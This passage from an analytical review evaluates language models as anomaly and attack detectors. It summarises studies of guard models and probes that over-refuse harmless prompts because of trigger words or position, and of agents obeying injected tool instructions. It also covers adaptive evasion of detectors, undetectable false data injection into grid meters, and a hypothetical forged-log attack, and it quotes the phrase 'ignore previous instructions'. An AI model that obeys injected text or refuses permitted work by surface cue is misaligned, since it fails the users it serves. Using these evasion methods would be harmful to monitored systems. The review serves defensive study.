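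However, the problem varies greatly between models. Ni tested three recent model families on questions about lists of 100 numbers. GPT-5.4 answered 98% correctly, Gemini 3 between 66% and 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 34%. When the models compared long decimals instead, Claude remained accurate at much greater lengths than the other two. An engineer therefore can't assume that a generally capable model reads sensor values well, or that all language models read them badly.

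Longer reasoning now helps with some numerical work. When Ni gave Gemini 3 a large reasoning budget, its accuracy on calculations with unusually long numbers rose from 63% to 85%. The larger budget used 21 times as many tokens per request and made the model slightly worse at calculations of ordinary length. Ni tested number skills, so the result doesn't refute the 2024 finding about anomalies, but it is a good reason not to assume that finding holds for current models.

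Plots have kept some of their advantage on SHAD, where images gave the best scores for identifying the type of failure, its severity and the affected measurement, although the highest of these scores was 21%. An image with 171 small plots may show too little detail in each one. A disk failure affected only four measurements on average, and those are easy to miss.

The amount of data can matter as much as its form. In the satellite tests, the models received 500 to 1,000 readings at a time when there was one signal. With several signals, they received 10 readings to detect anomalies and 20 to forecast, which covers five to ten seconds. Liu and colleagues chose these lengths because they worked best in preliminary trials, but ten seconds is a very short record for learning how a satellite normally behaves. GCAD used windows of only 15 seconds, but it had already learned from normal telemetry.

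### Putting normal data in the prompt

If a model does not know what is normal in a particular setting, the simplest remedy is to show it some normal data. Liu and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, they picked one normal sequence by hand and included it in every prompt. When they asked the model for anomalies directly, they also added three artificial anomalies with explanations. In the second, they searched the normal training data for the window most similar to the new one and put it in the prompt.

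When the models had to name the anomalies, F1 rose with the fixed examples by 11% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% for Qwen3, and alarms during a fault became more continuous. But the share of windows labeled correctly fell slightly for both models and stayed near 50%. The models probably just flagged more windows, which improves F1 on half-anomalous data even if the extra alarms are no better than guesses.

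The forecasting prompt is the fairer test of whether normal examples help, because it included only the normal sequence. Qwen3 improved by about 4% on both F1 and accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse by about 9% on both. Retrieving the most similar normal window made little difference overall. The one large gain was a 16% rise in Qwen3's F1 when the model was asked directly, and accuracy did not improve there either.

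The effect of adding examples can be unpredictable, as a case from a real satellite shows. On July 12, 2022, a gyroscope fault spread through the satellite's control system and eventually caused structural damage. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3 a 2,000-second recording with the fault starting halfway through. When forecasting without examples, the model detected the fault promptly but raised two false alarms before it, lasting 37 and 19 seconds. With the fixed example, it raised neither false alarm and reached 95% accuracy. With retrieved windows, it raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes.

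One event can't show which method is better, but it does show that normal data in the prompt don't always help. A single normal sequence leaves out most of the range of normal behaviour, and a model that takes it as the whole standard will reject other normal sequences. Choosing the most similar normal window instead may lead the model to accept a small fault.

A numerical detector trained on normal data learns from thousands of windows and stores the result in its weights. Each of Liu and colleagues' prompts contained only one normal window. Their results are good evidence that a single normal example helps little, but much weaker evidence about what a model could do with a long and varied record of normal operation.

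### What a model learns from text

The model may contain a standard for normal data that asking in words might not reveal. Hermary and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by converting the readings at each moment directly into a vector of the kind the model uses for a token, so the tokenizer could not split any numbers. They passed these vectors through GPT-2, Qwen2, Phi-3 or Mistral 7B and gave the output to an isolation forest, the detector that looks for records that random splits separate quickly.

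The method worked better than the same isolation forest run on the raw readings, perhaps because the models had learned something in training about what normal sequences look like. To test this, Hermary and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which removed everything the models had learned from text. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve on SWaT, the water treatment plant, averaged over several window lengths.

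| Model | Trained on text | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3 | 42.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 27.1 | 38.7 |

All four models did better on SWaT with random weights than with their trained ones. With interpolation, one of the study's three ways of converting readings into vectors, Qwen2 did better with its trained weights on three of the four datasets, while the other models did so on at most one. The performance came mostly from the network's structure, which mixes information from different moments and so makes unusual windows easier to separate. Random networks with a simpler design did not work nearly as well.

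The isolation forest also learned what normal data look like from the test recordings themselves, so the language model did not have to supply that standard. Even so, on WaDi, a water distribution system, every model had an AUC below 50%, whether trained or random, which means its scores ranked normal windows as slightly more suspicious than attacks.

The study is limited by its models, which date from 2019 to 2024, and by its inputs. Vectors made from sensor readings are unlike the models' training data, so the models may have had no way to apply what they had learned. Hermary and colleagues acknowledge that better conversion methods or some fine-tuning might change the result. A larger model did not help, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 did worse than the small one under the two better conversion methods. For now, the finding agrees with the earlier tests, in which GPT-2 learned to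 classify network flows as well from random weights as from pretrained ones.

### What training on plots changes

The strongest evidence that language models can learn what normal data look like comes from fine-tuning. In *Tiny but Trusted*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, on 2,576 plots of single series, each with the location of the anomaly and an explanation of what made it unusual. Larger models wrote the explanations, and the researchers used a scoring system to keep the best one for each plot. They tested the fine-tuned model on 740 other plots from the same public collections.

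| Model | Anomalies found, of 759 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast, untrained for the task | 242 | 837 | 26.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained for the task | 442 | 1,128 | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained for the task | 517 | 1,784 | 33.8% |
| The same Qwen model, trained on locations only | 516 | 393 | 61.9% |
| The same Qwen model, trained on locations and explanations | 576 | 223 | 73.9% |

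The untrained models again flagged too much, even when given plots. Training Qwen on locations alone removed nearly 1,400 false alarms but did not help it find more anomalies. Evidently, the model could already pick out most of the unusual stretches but could not distinguish the ones that mattered. Adding explanations to the training reduced false alarms further and helped the model find more anomalies. Zhou and Yu's finding that reasoning did not help thus applies to asking for it in the prompt, and training a model on good examples of reasoning may have a different effect.

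Some of the improvement may reflect the make-up of the test. The 740 plots contain 759 anomalies, or about one each. The untrained Qwen model flagged about three intervals per plot, and the fully trained model flagged 1.1. It may therefore have partly learned how many anomalies to report for this collection. In live monitoring, most windows contain no anomaly, so a model that flags about one per plot would raise many false alarms.

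That can't be the whole explanation, because the training also helped on a second benchmark with unfamiliar kinds of series and different definitions of an anomaly. F1 there rose from 49.5% to 62.9%, a smaller gain than on the first benchmark, as one would expect if some of the learning was specific to the first collection. The trained model was also sensitive to scale. When Zhou and colleagues zoomed in on the area around the anomaly, F1 on the first benchmark rose from 73.9% to 81.9%, though in practice nobody would know where to zoom.

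Each plot showed only one signal, which is often enough to tell what normal data look like. For example, a minute of regular heartbeats shows what the next beat should look like. A plot of the tank's level is not enough, because a flat line can be normal or impossible depending on the state of the valve, which would be on another plot.

### Knowledge, format or calibration

Poor calibration explains much of the over-flagging. It is also the easiest fault to fix, since labelled examples can teach a model when not to flag data, and software can set the threshold when the model only forecasts. But a new threshold helps only if the scores generally rank anomalies above normal data. In the satellite tests, both language models' forecasts also did worse than GCAD's on measures that do not depend on a threshold, so with several sensors, oversensitivity was not the only problem.

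Data format also matters, though how much probably depends on the model. A model that incorrectly answers a third of the questions about a list of numbers can't judge sensor data reliably. Format is a less convincing explanation for errors by a model that reads lists almost perfectly, as GPT-5.4 did, and reading a list correctly doesn't show what it should have contained.

The models' biggest gap is knowledge of the particular system, which general training on text is unlikely to supply. No book records how 171 measurements on a particular storage cluster vary together on an ordinary day. Including one normal example in the prompt doesn't reliably fill the gap. Fine-tuning can fill it if there are enough suitable records. Having a model write code from a statistical profile of the system can also work, because the profile describes what normal data look like.

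A short prompt can be enough when the standard is short. For the tank, an engineer could write that the level rises by 10 mm a minute when the valve is open and the pump is off, and that readings normally vary by 15 mm. The model could then check readings against these numbers, provided that it follows them even when the surrounding text suggests a different answer.

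## Whether models judge by evidence or by surface cues

A model can have a good standard of normal behaviour and still classify inputs by surface cues, which are features that accompany attacks but don't make an input an attack. For example, phishing emails often contain the word "urgent", and attacks on servers often involve rarely used services. But honest people also write urgent emails, and rarely used services have legitimate users. Such cues accompany attacks so often that a detector can score well by relying on them, and we can't tell from the score that it did.

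### Why cues are easier to learn

Training rewards a classifier for correct labels, however it arrives at them. Suppose nearly every attack in the training data contains the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and hardly any harmless prompt does. The model can get almost every label right by learning that one phrase. To judge by the evidence instead, it would have to work out who wrote each part of the prompt, what the user wanted, and whether any instruction conflicts with that. This is much harder to learn and would barely reduce the training error further.

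Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put this in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another. If z is the label and φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt x, they expect a model to rely on the feature when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

In correctly labelled data, no feature can predict the label better than the intent does, because the intent determines the label. A safer claim is that the feature predicts the label almost as well as the intent and is much easier to compute.

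A prompted classifier has probably learned similar associations from ordinary text. Many articles that mention "override" or "bypass" next to a computer command are about attacks, so those words may make the classifier more likely to output "attack".

Relying on a surface cue causes both misses and false alarms. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) measured both in *AgentDrift*. They generated 12,536 synthetic records of AI agents, which are language models that complete tasks by calling tools such as an inbox search or a bank transfer. In 5,536 records, a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, and the agent acts on it. In another 1,500, the agent reads such an instruction and refuses it. Ordinary tasks make up 4,000 records, and the other 1,500 show harmless tasks that look like attacks, such as one where a colleague asks by email for a document to be forwarded to the company's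 own audit address.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain counted how many records contain at least one of 26 suspicious terms, such as "audit", "transfer" or "per policy". The table applies their rates to a detector that flags any record containing one of these terms. The table leaves out attacks that the agent refused.

| | Term present (alarm) | Term absent (no alarm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 3,931 | 1,605 | 5,536 |
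| Harmless | 2,416 | 3,084 | 5,500 |

The detector misses 29% of the attacks because they contain none of the terms, and it flags 44% of the harmless records because they contain at least one. Its precision is 62%. If it required more terms to flag a record, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

This detector would seem much better on a test without the look-alikes. Only 24% of the ordinary tasks contain a suspicious term, so its precision on just the ordinary tasks and the attacks would be 80%. But 97% of the look-alikes contain one, a higher share than among the attacks.

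Other simple cues also miss attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked whether the agent sent anything to a recipient outside the user's organisation and contacts, and whether it used an outside web address. They found that 20.4% of attacks showed neither of these cues and none of the 26 terms. They also trained a logistic regression on six features, including these cues and the number of steps, and it caught 55% of attacks. It caught 88% of those in which the agent obeyed the attacker to the end, but only 8% of those in which the agent obeyed for a step or two and then recovered. To find the second kind, a detector has to compare each step with the user's request.

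### Warning flags on network flows

*From Flows to Words* (October 2025) deliberately gave cues to language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models judged network flows from the UNSW-NB15 dataset one at a time.

Without flags, the models often gave every flow the same label. Qwen 2.5 3B and TinyLlama both had an accuracy of 45.5% and a macro-F1 of 0.313, which is the macro-F1 a program would get if it always gave the same answer and was right 45.5% of the time. TinyLlama failed in this way even though its prompt included plain-language rules for spotting attacks.

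The researchers then had ordinary software check each flow for six warning signs and put the results at the top of the record:

- far more data going one way than the other;
- a very high packet rate;
- an unusual time-to-live value, which limits how many network devices a packet may pass through;
- implausible timing when the connection opened;
- a rare service or connection state;
- a short burst of traffic.

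With these flags, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 87 of the 102 attacks in a sample of 200 flows and mistook 28 of the 98 harmless flows for attacks, for a macro-F1 of 0.78.

Results were worse on larger samples. A 3-billion-parameter model was right about 70% of the time on 1,000 flows, and Qwen 2.5 7B with flags was right only 50% of the time on 2,000. *From Flows to Words* presents this as a sensitivity to scale, but the models judged each flow separately, so adding flows to the test can't have made any single verdict harder. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because random variation in a sample of 200 is only about six percentage points either way. Something else must have differed between the runs, such as the prompt, the flags or the mix of attacks, and the good result on the smaller sample may not hold when those change.

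The researchers tried to improve the results of the large run by using 300 of its flows to choose a new alarm threshold. On the other 1,700, the model then caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of the 851 harmless flows. Its F1 score was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for flagging every flow.

The model's errors were related to the flags. It tended to miss attacks with moderate numbers and few flags, and its false alarms typically came from short, harmless flows with lopsided traffic and a rare service. XGBoost, which received the original measurements and had learned from labelled flows, can catch an attack that doesn't cross any one threshold. It was 95% accurate on the collection's standard test data.

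It is also unclear what the language model added. A few lines of code could count the flags and raise an alarm at two or three, but *From Flows to Words* does not compare the model with a simple count. If the count did as well, the researchers' six rules would account for the detection.

### Probes that learn the phrasing

Fine-tuned classifiers and probes can pick up unintended cues. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones in *False Sense of Security*. Detecting harmful requests is a different problem from detecting injected instructions, but developers use the same kind of probe for both.

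The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, but they missed most harmful requests in new collections. One probe on Gemma 3 27B caught none of the requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. Across all the models and training sets, the best result on either collection was 43%.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how harmful questions are usually phrased. To check, they first trained a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences. It was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections, so a detector can do well there without understanding meaning.

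They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Finally, GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions. The table shows the share that the probes classified correctly for questions from AdvBench.

| Model | Original questions | Made harmless, same phrasing | Made harmless, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
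| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes labelled about three quarters of the harmless questions malicious until GPT-4o reworded them. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on sentence patterns, although the rewording may also have made the questions resemble the harmless training data in other ways. Individual words also affected the results. On a separate set of safe questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes labelled 40% to 80% of the questions malicious.

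The language models themselves seemed to do far better. When Wang and colleagues asked the same three models directly whether a request was safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. That may be right, but they report direct answers only for plainly harmful and plainly harmless collections, where a model that reacted to alarming words could also score well. The bread questions and the Python question would have been a better test.

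*AgentDrift* includes a similar test. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama 3.3 70B, which had generated their records, review each one against a checklist. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes, often because they contained "suspicious content". In a manual check of 1,200 records, including 200 look-alikes, 99.6% had correct labels, so nearly all of those rejections were wrong.

The figure of 1,494 somewhat overstates the evidence. About three quarters of the look-alikes mention $5,000, and about three quarters mention an internal audit address, so the reviewer repeated much the same mistake. It was also harsh in general, rejecting 96% of the records in which the agent obeyed the attacker to the end. In some of those rejections, it objected that the attack could be a legitimate compliance requirement, but it did not raise that possibility for the look-alikes, where the requirement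 was legitimate.

### Cues that identify the source

Researchers often build test data by combining collections, which can create cues unrelated to attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 collections of prompts, 11 of which were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier can label every prompt in those 11 correctly by recognising which collection it came from. For example, the prompts from the Enron archive all look like emails and are all harmless.

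Fomin measured the effect by training a probe on all but one collection and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, such as giving the two classes equal weight in training, but none eliminated the drop in AUC.

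An AUC of 0.912 is still far better than chance, so these probes had learned something that carried over to new data. They did much better than Wang and colleagues' probes, probably for two reasons. Fomin trained on many collections, while Wang and colleagues trained on only two at a time, and a more varied training set makes any one collection's style less useful as a cue. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of attacks caught, which, unlike AUC, can fall if the threshold is badly wrong for a new collection.

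*AgentDrift* has a more extreme cue of this kind, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain found and reported themselves. Each record is set in a "world" with an invented user, employer and contacts. The two researchers had planned one shared pool of 50 worlds for each of five areas, such as banking and email. But they started each area's jobs at the same time, before any job had saved its pool, so in four areas most jobs created their own. As a result, most worlds in those areas appear in only one kind of record.

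A simple lookup could exploit this by finding each test record's world in the training data and giving the label most common there. It used no information about what the agent did, yet it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "no attack". Its accuracy was 93% to 98% in the four affected areas, but only 47.7% in email, where every kind of record shared the same worlds.

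A language model fine-tuned on these records could learn the same thing from the users' names. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing names and addresses with placeholders, or making sure no world appears in both the training and test data. Without either measure, a score of 90% on this collection isn't evidence that a model can detect injections.

### Defences that refuse harmless prompts

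Li and colleagues examined whether defences that developers already use against prompt injection rely on surface cues. Five of the defences were guard models, which screen a prompt before it reaches the main model. Two others, StruQ and SecAlign, train the main model to resist injected instructions.

One experiment used prompts that each contained two unrelated, harmless exam questions. An unmodified Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused the second question 90% of the time and the first only 6%. Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes later. Refusing later instructions is close to what the defence is for, however, so the result counts as a failure only if the prompt format made clear that both questions came from the user.

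Another experiment tested words that are common in attacks. The table shows how often the guard models wrongly flagged three sets of harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
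| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are a fairer comparison than the first two because only the trigger words change between them. Li and colleagues stress the difference between the first two, which is as large as 49 points, and attribute it to the trigger words, but those columns use different prompts. Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms by more than half. LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half of the prompts without them, so something else about those prompts must have caused most of its errors. FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two thirds of ordinary prompts, so trigger words were not their main problem.

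Li and colleagues also argue that the defences work poorly on unfamiliar topics, but their evidence for this is weaker. They did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Almost all the averages they give for this claim match the scores from the two-question prompts, so the effect of position could explain the loss.

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), a later study of AI agents, found both misses and false alarms. Defence training made Llama 3 worse at refusing attacks that avoided familiar wording, and also made it refuse harmless technical documents that used words such as "bypass" and "override". A newer defence from Meta largely avoided the false refusals, so this kind of training doesn't have to produce them.

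### When text and numbers disagree

An operator might give a model sensor readings along with a technician's note or another program's forecast. If these conflict, the model may choose which to rely on by their format or position. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, tested this in August with seven open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

In one experiment, models had to predict whether a simulated risk level, which changed from minute to minute, would be above or below 0.5 a minute later. They received a list of readings and a short written summary that pointed in opposite directions. When given only the correct source, the models were nearly always right.

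When both sources covered the same period and nothing suggested that either was better, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama 3 and Mistral leaned towards the text, and Gemma 2 was the most balanced. These preferences aren't errors, because the prompt gave no reason to choose either source. But nearly all the models also gave more weight to whichever source came last, even though the order has no bearing on which is true. Reordering the answer options or reassigning their letters also changed one model's accuracy on conflicting evidence by an average of 20 points.

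In other tests, the prompt contained a reason to prefer one source. When the timestamps differed, the models usually followed the more recent source, correctly. They were worse at using information about reliability, such as a note that the summary came from partly corrupted data. Part of this comparison is unfair, because Carletti and colleagues made the numbers unreliable by deleting half of the readings, and the other half still clearly supported the wrong answer. Missing readings don't make the remaining ones false, so a careful analyst might have believed them too.

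The worst results came when the prompt included a wrong forecast from an "external forecasting tool". The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations, so the forecast contained no new measurements. Qwen3 and Gemma 2 often followed it anyway, and when it came after the correct evidence, their accuracy was often close to zero. Llama 3 and Mistral were much less affected.

Agreement between tools can mislead a model in a similar way. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) examined language models that investigate threats using the results of several tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted. When the models adopted a corrupted result, they cited the number of tools that agreed in 95% of their written reasons. Agreement is good evidence when the tools fail independently, but an attacker who can corrupt several of them can increase the number that agree on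 a false result.

*Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) reports that when sensor data were numerical, models believed a user's statement over the data, even though the data were correct in every test. The researchers say the models failed to use the data at all. Weighing the data and then trusting the user might have been sensible, since real sensors drift and break, but the researchers say the models did not do this.

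These results suggest a way to attack a monitoring system. Suppose the tank's readings correctly show the level rising towards its upper limit, and an attacker can't change them but can write in the maintenance log. The attacker adds a final entry saying that the level sensor has been reading too high since this morning and that the tank is half full. A model might believe the entry and dismiss the readings because the entry is text, is the most recent item, and comes last in the prompt. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a forged log entry at a plant. Qwen3's preference for numbers might protect it, and larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

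Telling the model to always believe the sensors would not be safe either, because in SWaT's attack 30 the attacker forged the sensor reading. A better defence is to check both claims against a source the attacker is less likely to control, such as the flow meter on the inlet pipe.

### When a cue is good evidence

Supporters of language models can reply that all detectors use cues, because none can observe an attacker's intent directly. Boosted trees use ports and packet sizes that often accompany attacks, and a human analyst becomes suspicious when an email contains the word "urgent". Purpose-built detectors can also learn the wrong cues, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) is about finding such shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted network traffic.

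By Bayes' rule, a surface cue c multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio P(c | attack) / P(c | harmless), so any cue with a ratio other than 1 is evidence. But the ratio depends on which harmless inputs the detector receives, as the rates from *AgentDrift* show.

| Cue | Attacks | Ordinary tasks | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one suspicious term | 71.0% | 23.9% | 97.3% |
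| A recipient outside the organisation and contacts | 53.7% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

A suspicious term triples the odds of an attack when the alternative is an ordinary task, but multiplies them by 0.73 when the alternative is a look-alike, which makes it weak evidence that the record is harmless. An outside recipient is the better cue because it multiplies the odds by about 5.4 in both cases. It is also closer to what makes many of these attacks harmful, which is that the agent sends something to a stranger. However, the ratio is stable partly because Pinjari and Saint-Germain told the generator to keep recipients in the look-alikes inside the organisation. An outside recipient would be much weaker evidence of an attack in a sales department, where staff write to new customers every day.

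One test of a cue is therefore whether it keeps its value when the data change. Fomin's version compares a feature's weight w in the full classifier with its weight w₋ᵢ after training without collection i:

r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w)

If a feature's weight stays at 2.0 whichever collection is missing, r is 1 and the feature probably reflects something common to many attacks. If the weight drops to 0.2 without one collection, r is 0.1 and the feature mostly recognised that collection. A negative r means the feature switched from indicating attacks to indicating harmless prompts, or the reverse. By this measure, between 28% and 44% of the most influential features that Fomin examined were shortcuts.

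This method needs access to the classifier's weights, which users of a commercial model don't have. They can test its verdicts by changing one thing at a time:

1. Keep the cue and remove the attack. The verdict should change to harmless.
2. Keep the attack and remove the cue. The verdict should usually stay the same if enough other evidence remains.

Suppose a tank's records show an open fill valve but exactly the same level at every reading, and a model correctly raises an alarm. Two changes to the records can test whether it is judging by evidence or by the repetition alone. Changing the valve to "closed" makes the repeated level normal, so the alarm should stop. Keeping the valve open and varying each reading by a millimetre or two removes the exact repetition, but the tank still fails to fill, so the alarm should continue. A model that gets both right is probably using the relation between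 the valve and the level. The tokens it cites as reasons are weaker evidence, because a model can cite one thing and rely on another.

The second change should make a good detector less certain if the cue was real evidence. A detector is at fault when a cue decides its verdict regardless of everything else. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that check programs for security flaws. It leaves the program unchanged and varies the notes from an analysis tool, including some that falsely call a piece of code safe or unsafe. Any change in the verdict must come from the notes, since nothing else has changed.

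Wang and colleagues' bread questions are an example of the first change, and the probes failed. The second change, which a real attacker has the most reason to make, is less common in these studies, although Li and Zhao's attacks without familiar wording come close to it.

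## Whether detection holds against an attacker who adapts

Removing a telltale cue is only one way to evade a detector. An adaptive attacker knows or learns how a detector works and designs inputs to get past it. Few of the tests described so far included such an attacker.

Recall on a fixed test set is an average over recorded attacks. If a detector catches 99 of 100 recorded attacks, an attacker who discovers the one it misses can use that attack every time, and the detector's recall against this attacker will be zero. Security therefore depends on how the detector handles the attack it is worst at, among those that would achieve the attacker's goal. A test set is unlikely to contain that attack, because the attacker chooses it after studying the detector.

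### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

Researchers who study image classifiers learned this years before anyone used large language models as detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One method retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class, "adversarial".

The retrained classifier caught 98.5% of the adversarial images that Carlini and Wagner had built to fool the original one. They then aimed the same attack at the retrained classifier. The attack starts from an image x and searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

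‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′).

The first term measures how much the image has changed. The second, ℓ(x′), falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between them. The attack succeeded every time, and on average the images needed only about 10% more change than before.

Another method left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network, which detected adversarial images with 98% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner combined the two networks into one function and attacked that, again with complete success. All ten methods failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

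An attacker who knows only how the detector was trained can often train a copy and attack the copy, because images that fool one model often fool another. Carlini and Wagner also warn that the obvious attack on a detector often fails where a better-designed one works, so a defence that survives one attempt may have faced a poor attack.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detecting an altered image sounds easier than classifying it correctly, since the detector only has to reject it. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely linked. Suppose a detector labels an original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every version within a distance ε of it. Anyone can then build a classifier that handles changes of up to ε/2:

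1. If the detector gives the altered image a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must label it correctly.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof helps check claims about detectors. A detector that handles 90% of images at a given distance implies a classifier that handles 90% at half that distance. In one standard test, the best classifier known reached about 79%, so a detection claim that implied 90% would be suspect. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

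This result covers only limited changes to a legitimate input, and it does not rule out detection. The proof has little bearing on a phishing email written from scratch, which may be very unlike any harmless email. Still, experiments on language models also suggest that attackers who adapt are hard to stop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

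### False readings that agree with one another

An attacker can sometimes forge sensor readings that no detector could distinguish from real ones. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) shows how to do this for power grids.

Grid operators cannot measure everything they need, so they estimate the state of the grid, x, from many meter readings. In a simplified model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where H describes how each meter responds to the state and e is measurement error. Software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then raises an alarm if the residual z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ implies, is large.

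Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. The first two report it directly and the third reports twice its value, so H = (1, 1, 2). If the meters are equally accurate, the best estimate is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6.

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 20 (true) | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 13, 10, 20 (one meter forged) | 10.5 | 2.5, −0.5, −1 | 7.5 |
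| 13, 13, 26 (all three forged) | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If the meters' errors have a variance of 1, an operator who accepts a false alarm 5% of the time would set the threshold at about 6. At that threshold, the single forged meter would raise an alarm but the three forged meters would not, even though they move the estimate six times as far from the truth.

The same thing happens whenever the attacker adds a change of the form Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

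(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

which is exactly the old one. In the example c is 3, so the attacker adds 3, 3 and 6. Random meter errors don't help the defender, because the attack leaves their contribution to the residual unchanged.

No person or program can detect this attack from the three values alone. Without an attack, the meters would also show 13, 13 and 26 if the true value were 13. A detector that receives only these numbers can therefore flag the attack only as often as it raises a false alarm when the true value is 13. A larger language model, a better prompt or a different way of writing the values as text would not change this.

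The attacker must know H and control the right meters, which in this example means all three. The share can be much smaller on a large grid. In Liu, Ning and Reiter's simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only ten to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate.

### What outside information can add

To catch the forged readings, a defender needs information that the attacker doesn't control. One protected meter is enough in the example. If the third meter must keep reporting 20, then 2c = 0 and no hidden error is possible. A digital twin can help for the same reason, but only if some of its data come from a source the attacker can't alter.

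Earlier readings can also help, because many physical quantities cannot change suddenly. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) compare each reading with what recent readings and the system's known behaviour would predict. They prove that their method rarely misses an attack above a certain size. The guarantee doesn't apply below that size, so an attacker might move the readings from 10 to 13 in many small steps.

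Consistency is a weak test even without an attacker. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a program that checks AI agents' statements about a power grid against measurements and a physical model. The program missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent.

A modern anomaly detector can score well on ordinary tests and still have similar blind spots. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied an anomaly detector on a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Other software used the same data to judge the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions to a single channel, with a false positive rate of about 3%.

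They then considered attackers who control one to four channels and want to change one particular judgement, such as whether the cooler is working. In 64.7% of the combinations of channels and judgements, the detector could not detect at least one small change that would shift the judgement. The detector tracked only eight combined measures of the data, and an attacker with four channels had eight settings to adjust. A version that tracked all 85 measures had no complete blind spots, but its response to some changes could still be weak.

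A blind spot for very small changes doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the detector may notice a larger change. Chebolu and colleagues therefore searched for working attacks in 680 cases. In 94 (14%), they made a faulty part appear healthier than it was without raising an alarm. They also tested a detector for crop data from five sources. Six of the 31 possible combinations of compromised sources gave an attacker a harmful blind spot. An independent check on fertiliser use reduced these to two, and a further check on planted area removed those two.

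### Rewritten phishing and scam messages

A phishing message is meant to trick its reader into revealing a password or taking some other harmful action. An attacker can word it in many ways, and language models have made rewording easy.

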